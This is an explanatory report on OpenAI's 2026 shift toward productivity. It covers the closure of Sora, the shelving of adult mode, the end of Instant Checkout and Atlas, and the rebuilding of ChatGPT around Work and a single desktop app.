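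Simo defended the TBPN acquisition in a memo OpenAI (2026) published the same day. She wrote that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us", and that OpenAI had a responsibility to make room for a constructive conversation about AI. TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, but its team would also help with OpenAI's marketing and report to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public affairs. Sam Altman called TBPN his favourite tech show and said he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026).

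A daily talk show has little to do with coding or business software, so the charge of inconsistency is fair. But it is less damaging than it looks, because a talk show needs hardly any compute and takes few engineers away from ChatGPT. Even a price of $300 million would be only about 3% of OpenAI's operating loss for the first quarter. The purchase makes most sense as expensive marketing. It suggests that OpenAI was mainly short of compute and engineers, and was willing to take on new projects that used little of either.

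### Where the two sides disagree on the facts

Nine months is too short to tell whether OpenAI has found a lasting advantage, but the two sides also disagree about past events, including why OpenAI cut its products. Simo blamed distraction and fragmentation. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Shocking No One, Fidji Simo, Would-Be Usurper, Is Out at OpenAI* (2026), described an abrupt pivot after OpenAI fell behind Anthropic in coding tools. Axios nearly welcomed the cuts, arguing that nobody can do everything at once with infrastructure this expensive. It also gave less flattering reasons, namely that the consumer products lost money, created legal risks and would have looked bad before a share offering.

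People who use ChatGPT for conversation may benefit if OpenAI cut Sora to save compute. But if OpenAI wanted to avoid lawsuits, conversation is a risk too, because families have sued the company over relatives who harmed themselves after long conversations with ChatGPT.

The critics and OpenAI often mean different things when they discuss whether chat got worse. A person might get better answers than a year ago, with no limit on messages, from a chat box that is harder to find and lacks the newest model. The complaints in July and November were mostly about the app and the allowances, while OpenAI's August improvements were to the answers and the free plan, so both sides could point to real changes.

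It is also unclear how much OpenAI still did for consumers. Critics expected new features to stop coming. Counting the features in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) won't settle this, because the entries are far from equal in value. One entry records that on 29 October OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowance on several of its most expensive plans. Another records that the next day it let people switch between two accounts on their phones.

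ChatGPT's weekly audience grew by about a third between February and the end of September, so there was no mass departure, though some long-standing users may have chatted less or moved to Gemini while newcomers took their place. Codex's user count doubled within days of its move into the ChatGPT app, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI змінить ChatGPT після хвилі критики користувачів* (2026), so its growth doesn't prove that people wanted agents.

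## Sora and the end of video generation

Sora was the best-known product that OpenAI closed in 2026, so it is the main test of whether the productivity shift ended a product that worked. Sora was first a model that makes video from a written description, which OpenAI previewed in February 2024. OpenAI then built an app, also called Sora, around a newer version of the model and launched it on 30 September 2025 with the post *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The app had a vertical feed of short clips like TikTok's, but AI had made all of them. Users could scan their faces and let other people put them into scenes. OpenAI called these likenesses "cameos" until a company named Cameo sued and won, according to iAfrica.

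OpenAI hoped to start a social network with the Sora app. It thought Sora 2 might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video", a reference to the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The app topped Apple's charts and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*.

### The closure

On Tuesday 24 March 2026, about a week after Fidji Simo's warning about side quests became public, the Sora team posted a farewell on X. OpenAI's executives had been debating Sora's future for some time, but the decision to drop it surprised people working on it. Reuters' *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney, sources say* (2026) reports that some of the Sora team heard only that morning. The day before, OpenAI had published a post about Sora's safety standards.

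The app and website closed on 26 April. Developers who had built Sora into their own products kept access until 24 September. OpenAI told users to export their videos and warned that it would eventually delete any they left behind. Its help page, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, adds that people with unused credits could spend them on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

OpenAI also dropped its plan, in place since early 2025, to let people make videos inside ChatGPT. For people who used ChatGPT rather than the Sora app, this mattered more than the app's closure. On the day of the announcement, Android Authority still expected the technology to live on in ChatGPT, in *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, and the timing is hard to ignore*. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the Sora team had proposed training a new model for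 video in ChatGPT, but the company decided that another video model would cost too much.

Paying subscribers also lost video generation. The $20 Plus plan had included a limited number of 15-second clips, and the $200 Pro plan a better model and clips of up to 25 seconds. Both groups could still make images in ChatGPT.

### The Disney agreement

In December 2025 Disney had agreed to let Sora's users make videos with more than 200 of its characters for three years, and to buy a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. It also planned to show some of the videos on its streaming service. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have paid for the characters entirely in stock warrants, which give their holder the right to buy shares at a set price, rather than in cash.

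OpenAI and Disney staff met to work on a Sora project on the Monday evening before the announcement. Half an hour after the meeting, the Disney team learned that OpenAI was dropping Sora. "It was a big rug-pull," a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The deal had never closed, so no money had changed hands, and Disney's characters had not yet reached users. Sam Altman later said he felt "terrible" about his conversation with Disney's new chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, according to Business Today (2026). The companies said they were looking for other ways to work together.

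Losing the $1 billion probably hurt OpenAI less than the headlines implied, since it was raising another $10 billion from other investors that same week (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*). Still, a company doesn't give up an investment of that size and embarrass a partner like Disney just to tidy up a minor product, so OpenAI evidently had a higher priority.

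### A shrinking audience

Appfigures, a firm that estimates app downloads and spending, recorded a quick rise and an almost equally quick fall.

| Month | Estimated downloads | Estimated in-app spending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5 million | |
| November 2025 | 3.2 to 3.3 million | |
| December 2025 | 2.2 million | $540,000 |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million | $367,000 |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million | |

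The figures up to January come from Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* and ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*, and February's come from iAfrica. The fall in December was a bad sign because people usually install more apps over the holidays.

Sora was losing active users as well as new downloads. The Journal reported that its daily users peaked at about a million and then fell below 500,000. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* gives Sora about 5 million monthly users, at a time when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users.

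The strongest evidence that people liked the app comes from the team that made it. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an account of an interview with them, reports that nearly all users made a video on their first day and that 70% of those who came back made another. The team had designed the feed to encourage making videos rather than endlessly watching them. But the 70% figure covers only people who returned, and their number was falling. The design was also expensive, because making a clip ties up several powerful chips for minutes, while showing one costs a video app almost nothing.

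### Was it $1 million a day or $15 million?

Reports of what Sora cost to run differ by a factor of fifteen. The higher figure is an estimate that Forbes made in the autumn of 2025, when the app was new. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly hemorrhages $15 million/day on AI slop videos* quotes the calculation, which starts from work by Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald:

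1. A ten-second video takes about 40 minutes of chip time, spread over several chips, and renting a chip costs just under $2 an hour. That makes about $1.30 a video.
2. The app has an estimated 4.5 million users, of whom a quarter post ten videos a day on average. That makes about 11.3 million videos a day.
3. Multiplying the two gives nearly $15 million a day, or $5.4 billion a year.

The cost per video is a reasonable guess, since OpenAI was then charging developers a similar amount, $1 for a ten-second clip. The number of videos is a much weaker guess. It assumes that more than 1.1 million people, a quarter of 4.5 million, were each posting ten videos a day. That is more than the total number of people who used the app on its best days, according to the Journal.

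The lower figure comes from the Journal's report on the closure. As quoted by Kotaku, the report cites one person familiar with the matter, who put the loss at "roughly a million dollars a day." That is a loss after whatever revenue the source counted, not a running cost. A single unnamed source is weak evidence, but that person may have seen OpenAI's accounts, which Forbes had not.

Both figures could be based on a similar cost per video. At $1.30 each, $1 million a day pays for about 770,000 videos. With somewhat fewer than 500,000 daily users, that is between one and two videos per person, which is much more plausible than ten. The figures would then differ mostly in how many videos people made, and partly in timing, because the audience had halved by the spring. The $1 million figure is the better one for the months before the closure.

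Sora earned very little. The app took in about $2.1 million from in-app purchases over its lifetime, or about $12,000 a day between launch and the announcement.

| | At $1 million a day | At $15 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime in-app revenue would have covered | about two days | under three and a half hours |
| In-app revenue per $100 spent | about $1.20 | about 8 cents |
| Share of OpenAI's operating loss, first quarter of 2026 | about 1% | about 15% |

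PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) stated as fact that Sora cost $15 million a day and "only ever made $1.4 million". The cost figure is an estimate for the app's busiest period, while the revenue figure runs only to January and leaves out subscriptions, which brought in most of Sora's revenue according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

Nobody has published how many people subscribed to use Sora. To cover a loss of $1 million a day, OpenAI would have needed about 1.5 million extra Plus subscribers, assuming they added no other costs. That seems out of reach for an app with half a million daily users, many of them on free accounts. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, had already called its economics "completely unsustainable" in October 2025, and Altman doubted that advertising could pay for the compute.

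### Reactions

Few people outside OpenAI and Disney seem to have mourned Sora. *Sora Is Shutting Down (Apparently)* (2026), a half-joking farewell on the blog SiliconSnark, praised it as a "chaotic, delightful" creative tool. But the coverage hardly mentions ordinary users, though several hundred thousand people still opened the app every day and some must have minded losing it.

The photography and technology press was mostly scornful. PetaPixel thought Sora was closer to "a silly toy" than a serious product. 404 Media called it a "copyright infringement machine" and recalled that people had used it to make videos of men strangling women. Actors, animators and illustrators had feared that it would take their work, but The Next Web observed that the app "had not replaced anyone" in its six months. They still have reason to worry, because other companies' video models are improving.

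Sam Gregory runs Witness, a nonprofit that campaigns against deceptive AI video. He was not sorry to lose a tool for making what he called "AI slop", but the closure still angered him. He told Field that things seemed to change only for business reasons, never because of the harm, and that Sora had got people used to doubting whatever they saw, including footage of war. "The consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone," he said. His complaint about OpenAI's motives is fair, and it fits the company's own explanation, which did not mention harm.

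### No return by late 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have offered video generation again. In mid-November, its Sora 2 launch post still carried a notice that the product was no longer available, with a link to image creation in ChatGPT.

Sora may return under another company. In September, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Peebles was starting a video company for film-makers with Katzenberg, a veteran Hollywood executive. A month later, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* described talks about handing OpenAI's model to the new company. The company would adapt Sora and sell it as a professional tool, and OpenAI would receive shares in return, according to the summary in 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). The two sides had not settled the terms, including whether the company would get the model's weights, the numbers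 that make up a trained model, which AI companies usually guard closely.

If the deal goes through, it will help professional filmmakers, but it would not bring back the feed or add video generation to ChatGPT. The deal suggests that OpenAI thought the model still had value, but not enough to justify running it on OpenAI's own chips.

### Why OpenAI gave up video

OpenAI gave no reason in its farewell post for shutting down Sora. A spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026) that the decision came "as we focus and compute demand grows", and that Sora's researchers would work on simulating the physical world to help robots. Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had sometimes had to stop projects that were going well because something more important was about to work. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*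 quotes him comparing the decision to one OpenAI made around GPT-3, an early language model. OpenAI closed its robotics project, among others, at that time, and now gives robotics as its reason for keeping the Sora team.

Altman's comparison is too favorable to the app. It had lost half its daily users and its revenue covered about 1% of its losses, so it was failing before Simo mentioned side quests. OpenAI would probably have closed it or let it decline under any strategy.

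Sora's loss of a million dollars a day was only about 1% of what OpenAI was losing at the time. The compute was more valuable than the money. At Mathivanan's rental price, a million dollars a day pays for about 21,000 chips running around the clock, and OpenAI reportedly moved Sora's capacity to a new model for coding and business products, code-named Spud, before it announced the closure. Staying in video would also have meant training a successor, because Sora 2 Pro had slipped to 19th on a leaderboard of video models kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Google, ByteDance and others were ahead, and some of them owned huge video platforms that supplied training data and an audience.

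Legal risk was real but probably a secondary reason for closing Sora. Sora had used copyrighted characters unless their owners objected, and the estates of dead celebrities had complained about videos of them. Axios points out that the closure removed a whole category of copyright and safety claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* reports that people inside OpenAI also worried that low-quality videos would damage its brand. But the Disney agreement was a way to replace infringement with licences, and OpenAI was still promising to strengthen Sora's safeguards the day before it announced the closure. OpenAI would have had little reason to make that agreement or that promise if it were closing Sora mainly for fear of lawsuits.

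The productivity shift, together with the compute shortage behind it, best explains why OpenAI also cut off developers, who paid for each clip, and cancelled video in ChatGPT. The app's failure doesn't explain those decisions, and Google and xAI continued with video, so leaving it was a choice. Because of the shift, OpenAI closed an app that was already failing, but ChatGPT's users also lost a feature that might have worked. People who tired of a feed of strangers' AI videos might still have liked to turn a child's drawing into a short cartoon during a chat.

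## Erotic chat, in-app checkout and the Atlas browser

In the week that OpenAI announced the end of Sora, it also put an erotic version of ChatGPT on hold and stopped handling purchases inside the chat. In July it retired Atlas, its web browser. Despite their timing, these decisions seem to have been largely separate rather than a single retreat from consumers. The projects had little in common, and OpenAI had begun to back away from two of them early in March, probably before Fidji Simo warned staff about side quests.

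### Adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman promised that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversation for adults who had verified their age. He wrote on X that the principle was to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI had recently announced parental controls and a system for estimating users' ages, and Altman was confident that it could keep children out. The planned feature, which became known as adult mode, would have covered text only, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

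Many people doubted that the age filters would work. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban said the plan could "backfire hard" because parents wouldn't trust the filters (Fortune, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, had already opened an inquiry into how chatbots deal with minors.

OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again to focus on higher priorities, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). By 26 March the delay had become indefinite. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding anything. The FT also reported that people inside the company had discussed scrapping the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as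 advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

Opposition had been building since January, when OpenAI briefed its own advisory council on wellbeing about erotic mode and the members unanimously objected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, they argued that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would always find a way to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI was then facing at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for contributing to deaths, and in a document for investors it had listed them among the main risks to its business.

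Some employees also asked what erotica had to do with OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Some investors objected on commercial grounds, saying OpenAI would be risking its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, though it is also easier to measure in money than the advisers' objection.

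OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found this harder to reverse than they expected. When they trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

### Twelve million minors, very roughly

Adult mode depended on telling adults from children. OpenAI began rolling out its age-prediction system on 20 January 2026. The system uses signals such as the user's stated age, the account's age and the times of day it is active to guess whether the user is an adult. Adults wrongly classified as minors can correct the mistake by sending a selfie to Persona, a company that verifies ages.

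For an erotic chatbot, the dangerous error is mistaking minors for adults. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, and that around 100 million under-age people used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, ChatGPT would have treated about 12 million minors as adults. The Next Web puts the error rate at about 10%, which would mean 10 million, and even a 1% rate would mean a million.

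These totals are rough. The 12% figure describes the system at one stage of its development, and OpenAI may have improved it since. The 10% figure may not measure the same thing, because The Next Web describes it as the share of users the system misclassifies, which could include adults mistaken for children. The 100 million is also an estimate, because OpenAI doesn't know for certain which users are under age.

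The sum also counts minors who could have got in, whether or not they would have tried. Engadget wrote that the error rate would have meant "millions of minors accessing erotic chats", which assumes that a large share of them would have tried, and many wouldn't have. But minors who did want to get in could have used a parent's account, which the error rate wouldn't count, or learned how to make their own look like an adult's.

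It is also unclear whether age prediction would have been the only barrier. The Decoder mentions planned age verification for users over 18, while The Next Web says OpenAI relied on prediction instead of strict identity checks. If OpenAI had required an identity document from everyone who wanted erotica, far fewer than 12 million minors would have been able to use it.

OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both claims may be true. OpenAI could have made the system stricter, but it would then have wrongly flagged more adults as minors. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, roughly 800 million of them adults. If a stricter setting had wrongly flagged 5% of those adults, 40 million people would have had to send in a selfie to get ordinary ChatGPT back. An error rate that is tolerable for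 deciding who sees an advert is much harder to defend for deciding who can access erotica.

The productivity shift explains the delay in early March better than it explains the indefinite pause. OpenAI attributed the delay to other priorities. The news agency AFP, in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), also linked the pause to OpenAI's wish to drop peripheral projects. But the advisers had objected in January, and the training problems and the error rate would have been obstacles to adult mode under any strategy. Compute can't have mattered much, since an erotic text conversation needs no more compute than any other long chat.

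The shift to productivity gave OpenAI less reason to persist with erotic chat. Investors were keener on an app that combined ChatGPT with coding tools, according to the FT, and a company trying to win cautious corporate customers has more to lose from a scandal over children and erotica. That probably made the decision easier, though the safety problems would have been reason enough.

Of everything OpenAI dropped that month, adult mode was the most relevant to conversation, because it would have widened the range of subjects people could raise. Dropping it didn't take away anything users already had. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests. OpenAI's release notes through the end of October don't list it either.

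OpenAI also found a more cautious use for its age predictions. In August, it began moving every user it identified as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, a version that avoids romantic language and never implies that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). The change makes ChatGPT less of a companion for teenagers, but OpenAI made it for safety rather than productivity.

### Buying things in the chat

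Instant Checkout, which OpenAI launched at the end of September 2025, let people in the United States buy a product without leaving the conversation. Someone looking for a present for a potter could ask ChatGPT for suggestions and choose a set of tools from a seller on Etsy, the marketplace for handmade goods. If the seller supported the feature, the buyer could then confirm the delivery and payment details and place the order in the chat. The feature worked on the free, Plus and Pro plans. According to TechInformed, OpenAI planned to add baskets with more than one item and shops that use Shopify's online store software.

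Fortune (2025) explained at the launch that shops had to supply ChatGPT with detailed product data in a fixed format, or it couldn't recommend their goods. OpenAI had a technical standard for this, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The first Shopify brands, Spanx, Skims and Glossier, joined on 20 November.

Few others followed. Shopify has millions of merchants, but its president told an investor conference on 3 March 2026 that only around a dozen were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*.

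OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many people bought anything, but The Information reported that OpenAI's staff had noticed people researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there. Several people involved also told Modern Retail (2026) that the feature didn't drive sales.

A Forrester survey from the same month fits this. Among people in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly use AI tools to find answers, general questions and product research were the most common uses and completing a purchase was the least common, according to *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. The result is less damning than it looks, because Instant Checkout had launched only in the United States, so British and Canadian respondents had little chance to try it. Americans didn't have much to buy either, with so few Shopify brands taking part. Low sales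 may have discouraged shops from joining, but having so few shops must also have limited sales.

OpenAI ended Instant Checkout in stages. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates its quiet removal to 4 March. Around then, according to Retail Insight Network, a spokesperson said that "Instant Checkout is moving to Apps", meaning the apps that retailers run inside ChatGPT. OpenAI explained the change more fully on 24 March, the day it announced Sora's closure. Its *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the company's first attempt at a checkout had been less flexible than it wanted, and that merchants would now use their own checkouts while OpenAI worked on helping people find products.

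This flexibility was mostly for merchants, who want to recognise returning customers, apply loyalty points and suggest a second item, and would rather not leave the sale to a chatbot. Walmart, which had signed up for Instant Checkout, introduced an app inside ChatGPT with its own accounts, loyalty scheme and payments. Shoppers buying from a Shopify store would finish the purchase on the store's website, in a browser within ChatGPT.

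Shoppers therefore lost the short cut of in-app checkout, but OpenAI evidently still meant to help people shop. In the same announcement, it introduced side-by-side comparisons of price, reviews and features, and let people upload a picture to find similar items. Free users got these improvements too. Target, Sephora, Best Buy and other large chains were already supplying product data. OpenAI had also just agreed a partnership with Amazon, which was investing $50 billion in it, and Forrester thought the two companies might come to dominate shopping through AI.

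Low use, weak sales and reluctant merchants are enough to explain why OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout. If Forrester's date is right, OpenAI removed the feature before Simo announced the shift at a staff meeting, though her priorities may already have been influencing decisions.

Buying through ChatGPT returned in November in a form that suits the shift to productivity much better. In September, OpenAI had introduced "dots", agents that keep working towards a person's goals between conversations. On 13 November it added ChatGPT Wallet, described in its *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), so that a dot could pay for a sweater or a hotel room. The user saves a card once, then checks the seller, items and total for each purchase and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. The dot never receives the real card number.

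Instant Checkout had been open to free users, but OpenAI first offered dots on the Pro and Business Premium plans, and as an optional beta to Enterprise customers, so the new way of buying started with its best-paying customers. It may work better than Instant Checkout, because an agent that can use ordinary websites doesn't have to wait for each shop to sign up.

### Atlas

Atlas was a web browser with ChatGPT in a sidebar. Users could ask about the page they were reading without copying text across, and Atlas could remember pages they had visited and use them in later answers. It launched on 21 October 2025 for Mac users on every individual plan, including the free one. Plus, Pro and Business subscribers could also try an agent that carried out tasks on websites. OpenAI promised versions for Windows and phones, but the removal instructions it published after Atlas closed cover only Macs.

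Atlas is the clearest case of a product that ended because of the productivity shift. Simo's March memo named it as one of three products that would be combined into a single desktop app. OpenAI released that app on 9 July and announced the same day that it would wind down the separate browser. Atlas stopped working on 9 August, less than ten months after its launch.

OpenAI wrote that it was moving Atlas's "browser-based agentic capabilities" into ChatGPT and Codex. Most of what Atlas did with ChatGPT survived in some form:

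- The new desktop app has a built-in browser with tabs and downloads, in which an agent can carry out tasks.
- People who want ChatGPT beside the page they are reading can use an extension for Google's Chrome browser. At the end of August OpenAI extended it to Microsoft Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, although Opera doesn't get the side chat.
- Since late August, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to let ChatGPT's Work agent use websites that require a login, from the web or a phone.

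For someone who used Atlas mainly to ask about web pages, the extension is a fair replacement, and perhaps a better one, since it lets them keep their familiar browser. People who used Atlas as their everyday browser had more trouble. They had a month to switch, and Notebookcheck warned six days before the deadline that nothing would transfer automatically. Users had to export their bookmarks and save any open tabs they wanted to keep, and they could also move their passwords and cookies to the desktop app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* tells those who missed the deadline to contact support, but says "recovery is not guaranteed." Their ChatGPT conversations were safe because OpenAI stored them separately.

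Atlas's memory of visited pages has no exact successor. The closest is Computer History, an optional feature that OpenAI added to the Mac app in August. It records what a person does in selected apps and websites so that ChatGPT can refer to it later. It covers more than a browser could, but only Pro, Business and Enterprise customers can use it. Free users can still ask about the page on their screen, but they have to find an earlier page again before they can ask about it.

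OpenAI's motives here fit Simo's explanation in March quite closely. She had complained about the cost of maintaining too many apps. Even a browser built on Chromium, the free software that underlies Chrome, is expensive to maintain, partly because it needs constant security updates. Most of the functions OpenAI chose to develop further help an agent complete a task.

### Pulse and the agents delayed in December

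Altman postponed Pulse and the health and shopping agents in December 2025, during the code red, to free people to improve the chatbot. That decision was separate from the shift to productivity and had nearly the opposite aim. None of the three simply disappeared afterwards.

When Altman delayed Pulse, Pro subscribers had already had a preview since September 2025. OpenAI presented it in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) with the slogan "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". Each night ChatGPT researched subjects it predicted the user would care about, based on past chats and, with permission, email and calendar. In the morning it presented the results as illustrated cards. Someone who had asked about growing vegetables might get advice on which tomatoes to plant.

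The December delay therefore can't have affected Pulse's first release. It presumably held up improvements or a launch on cheaper plans, which never came. OpenAI continued some work on Pulse. On 17 December, about two weeks after the memo, it let Pro users manage their scheduled tasks there, which are instructions that ChatGPT carries out at set times, such as checking the news about a football club every Friday.

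Six months later the tasks replaced Pulse. On 17 June 2026 OpenAI announced that Pulse would close after 14 days and suggested that users ask for a daily briefing as a scheduled task instead. OpenAI explained in *ChatGPT Pulse* that people found this sort of help most useful when it was personal, led to action and was under their control. It also reported "strong engagement with tasks" after adding them to Pulse.

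OpenAI gave no usage figures to support this explanation, but it is believable. Pulse predicted what people wanted to know, while a scheduled task starts with a user's request. The change also suited the productivity shift, since a tool for recurring jobs is more useful at work than a morning page of items a user might like. Still, the wider public gained from it. OpenAI never offered Pulse below the Pro plan, but Plus subscribers got the new scheduled tasks in June. In August, free users could have up to three, each running at most once a day, which is enough for a morning briefing.

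The health project went ahead. OpenAI gave a small group of users access to ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, little more than a month after the code red. On 23 July it began offering a new version to US adults on the free plan and the paid individual plans. It is uncertain whether this is the health agent Altman had in mind, because ChatGPT Health answers questions rather than doing things for the user, such as booking a blood test.

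Shopping is harder to date because OpenAI released it in stages. A week before the code red, it launched shopping research, which asks what a person needs, searches the web and writes a buyer's guide. This was a kind of agent, but users still had to make the purchase themselves. The March 2026 improvements also focused on finding products. OpenAI didn't release an agent that could both choose a product and pay for it, with the user's approval, until ChatGPT Wallet in November, nearly a year after Altman's memo.

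The productivity shift was the main reason for only two of the cuts, the end of Atlas and the cancellation of video inside ChatGPT.

| Project | Outcome | Best-supported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sora app | Closed on 26 April 2026 | Heavy losses and a shrinking audience |
| Video inside ChatGPT | Cancelled in March 2026 | Productivity shift and scarce compute |
| Adult mode | On hold indefinitely since March 2026 | Risks to minors and vulnerable users, for little expected gain |
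| Instant Checkout | Removed in March 2026; merchants use their own checkouts | Few merchants and few sales |
| Atlas | Stopped working on 9 August 2026; most functions moved to the desktop app and browser extensions | Productivity shift: one desktop app instead of several |
| Pulse | Delayed in December 2025; closed around 1 July 2026 | Scheduled tasks did a similar job |
| Health agent | Delayed in December 2025; a related product, ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026 | Code red caused the delay; no cut |
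| Shopping agent | Delayed in December 2025; dots could make purchases from November 2026 | Code red caused the first delay; weak demand for in-chat buying may have prolonged it |

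## How the ChatGPT app was rebuilt around work

OpenAI closed Atlas to have one desktop app instead of several. Building that app took most of 2026 and probably affected more people than any of the closures, because it changed where they typed questions and looked for old conversations. In July OpenAI split ChatGPT into one part for talking and another for work, and in November it began to rejoin them.

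### New managers, same app

OpenAI's first plan for a "superapp" was narrower than the word suggests. eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push* described a superapp as a single platform for chat, search, productivity, payments and shopping, but Fidji Simo's March plan covered only three desktop programs. Ordinary users saw no difference that month or for three months afterwards.

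In early April, before she could carry out the plan, Simo told staff that she was taking "several weeks" of medical leave. She had relapsed with postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that makes the heart race when a person stands up. Axios reported that she had put off medical tests and new treatments to avoid missing a day of work. Greg Brockman took over the product teams in her absence. Her leave lasted three months, and in July she gave up her full-time role.

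By then Brockman's temporary job had become permanent. In May he combined the teams behind ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's service for developers into a single organisation, which Digital Applied (2026) dates to the 16th. The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* quotes his memo, in which he promised to merge ChatGPT and Codex into "one unified agentic experience for all". In the same reorganisation, Thibault Sottiaux was promoted and Nick Turley moved off ChatGPT, so the person who knew Codex best now ran ChatGPT too. In July, as one might have expected, this team built what was more or less Codex with a chatbot attached.

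In June the Financial Times described the coming redesign, with its coding tools and agents, as the biggest overhaul of ChatGPT since its launch. The changes users saw that month were much smaller. On 26 June, for example, OpenAI gave Business subscribers a simpler menu for choosing how long the model should think, with settings from Instant to Extra High. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes, Instant could switch to Medium automatically when a question needed more thought. This suited people who just wanted an answer, but two weeks later OpenAI gave them another choice to make.

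### The release of 9 July

On 9 July OpenAI released ChatGPT Work and a new desktop app. Bonifacic (2026) called the app the long-awaited superapp in *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*. It had three parts: Chat for conversation, Work for longer tasks and Codex for software.

Someone using Work gives it a goal rather than a question. The agent breaks the goal into steps, collects what it needs from files, websites and connected apps such as Gmail or Slack, and produces finished work such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. It can continue for hours. The user can watch, answer its questions, change direction and approve important actions, or tell it to repeat the job every Monday. In the desktop app, Work can also use files on the person's computer and operate other programs by clicking and typing in the background.

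The long running time was the main advance over OpenAI's earlier tools. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) recalls the site's earlier test of the Atlas agent, which tended to stop after a few minutes. Most errands worth delegating take longer than that.

| | Chat | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Questions, searches, brainstorming and conversation | Tasks with several steps |
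| Usual result | An answer | A document, spreadsheet, presentation, report or website |
| On the web and phones | Every plan | Plus and more expensive plans; not Free or Go |
| In the desktop app | Every plan | Every plan, including Free |

OpenAI introduced Work on the web and phones in stages. Pro, Enterprise and university customers got it on the first day, and Plus and Business customers over the next few days. The desktop app was supposed to be open to everyone at once, but The Decoder found that the Windows link on the download page still led to the old Codex app. Under this rollout, people on the free plan could give ChatGPT a long task on a computer but not on a phone.

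The launch announcement gave them little reason to. OpenAI suggested starting with a month-end budget variance, a marketing campaign brief or preparation for a sales meeting. Its suggestions for repeated tasks involved Slack updates, dashboards and customer feedback. A month earlier, Sottiaux had talked about booking a family's holiday and helping a child with trigonometry. The technology could still do such things, but the announcement left them out. An earlier agent had reportedly failed because nobody knew what it was for, and this time OpenAI suggested uses only for people with office jobs.

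OpenAI had some evidence that Codex's technology was useful beyond programming. More than a million of its five million weekly users were using it for other kinds of work, whereas in March an outside guess had put everything except coding at a low single-digit percentage of use. The first figure counts people and the second counts use, so the real change may be smaller than it appears. Those million people had also gone looking for a coding tool, so they are a poor guide to what someone with a question about a rash would want.

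### Why the old app became "Classic"

The new ChatGPT app grew out of the Codex app. For people who already had Codex on their computers, a regular update turned it into ChatGPT. They could keep Codex as the opening view and keep its icon. People with the old ChatGPT app had to download the new one, and the old app stayed on their computers under the name ChatGPT Classic.

OpenAI needed a second name because two programs could now be installed on the same computer. In July it promised that Classic would keep getting new models, bug fixes and security patches, while Work and Codex would be available only in the new app. That was a reasonable offer to people who only wanted to chat, as long as OpenAI kept its promise.

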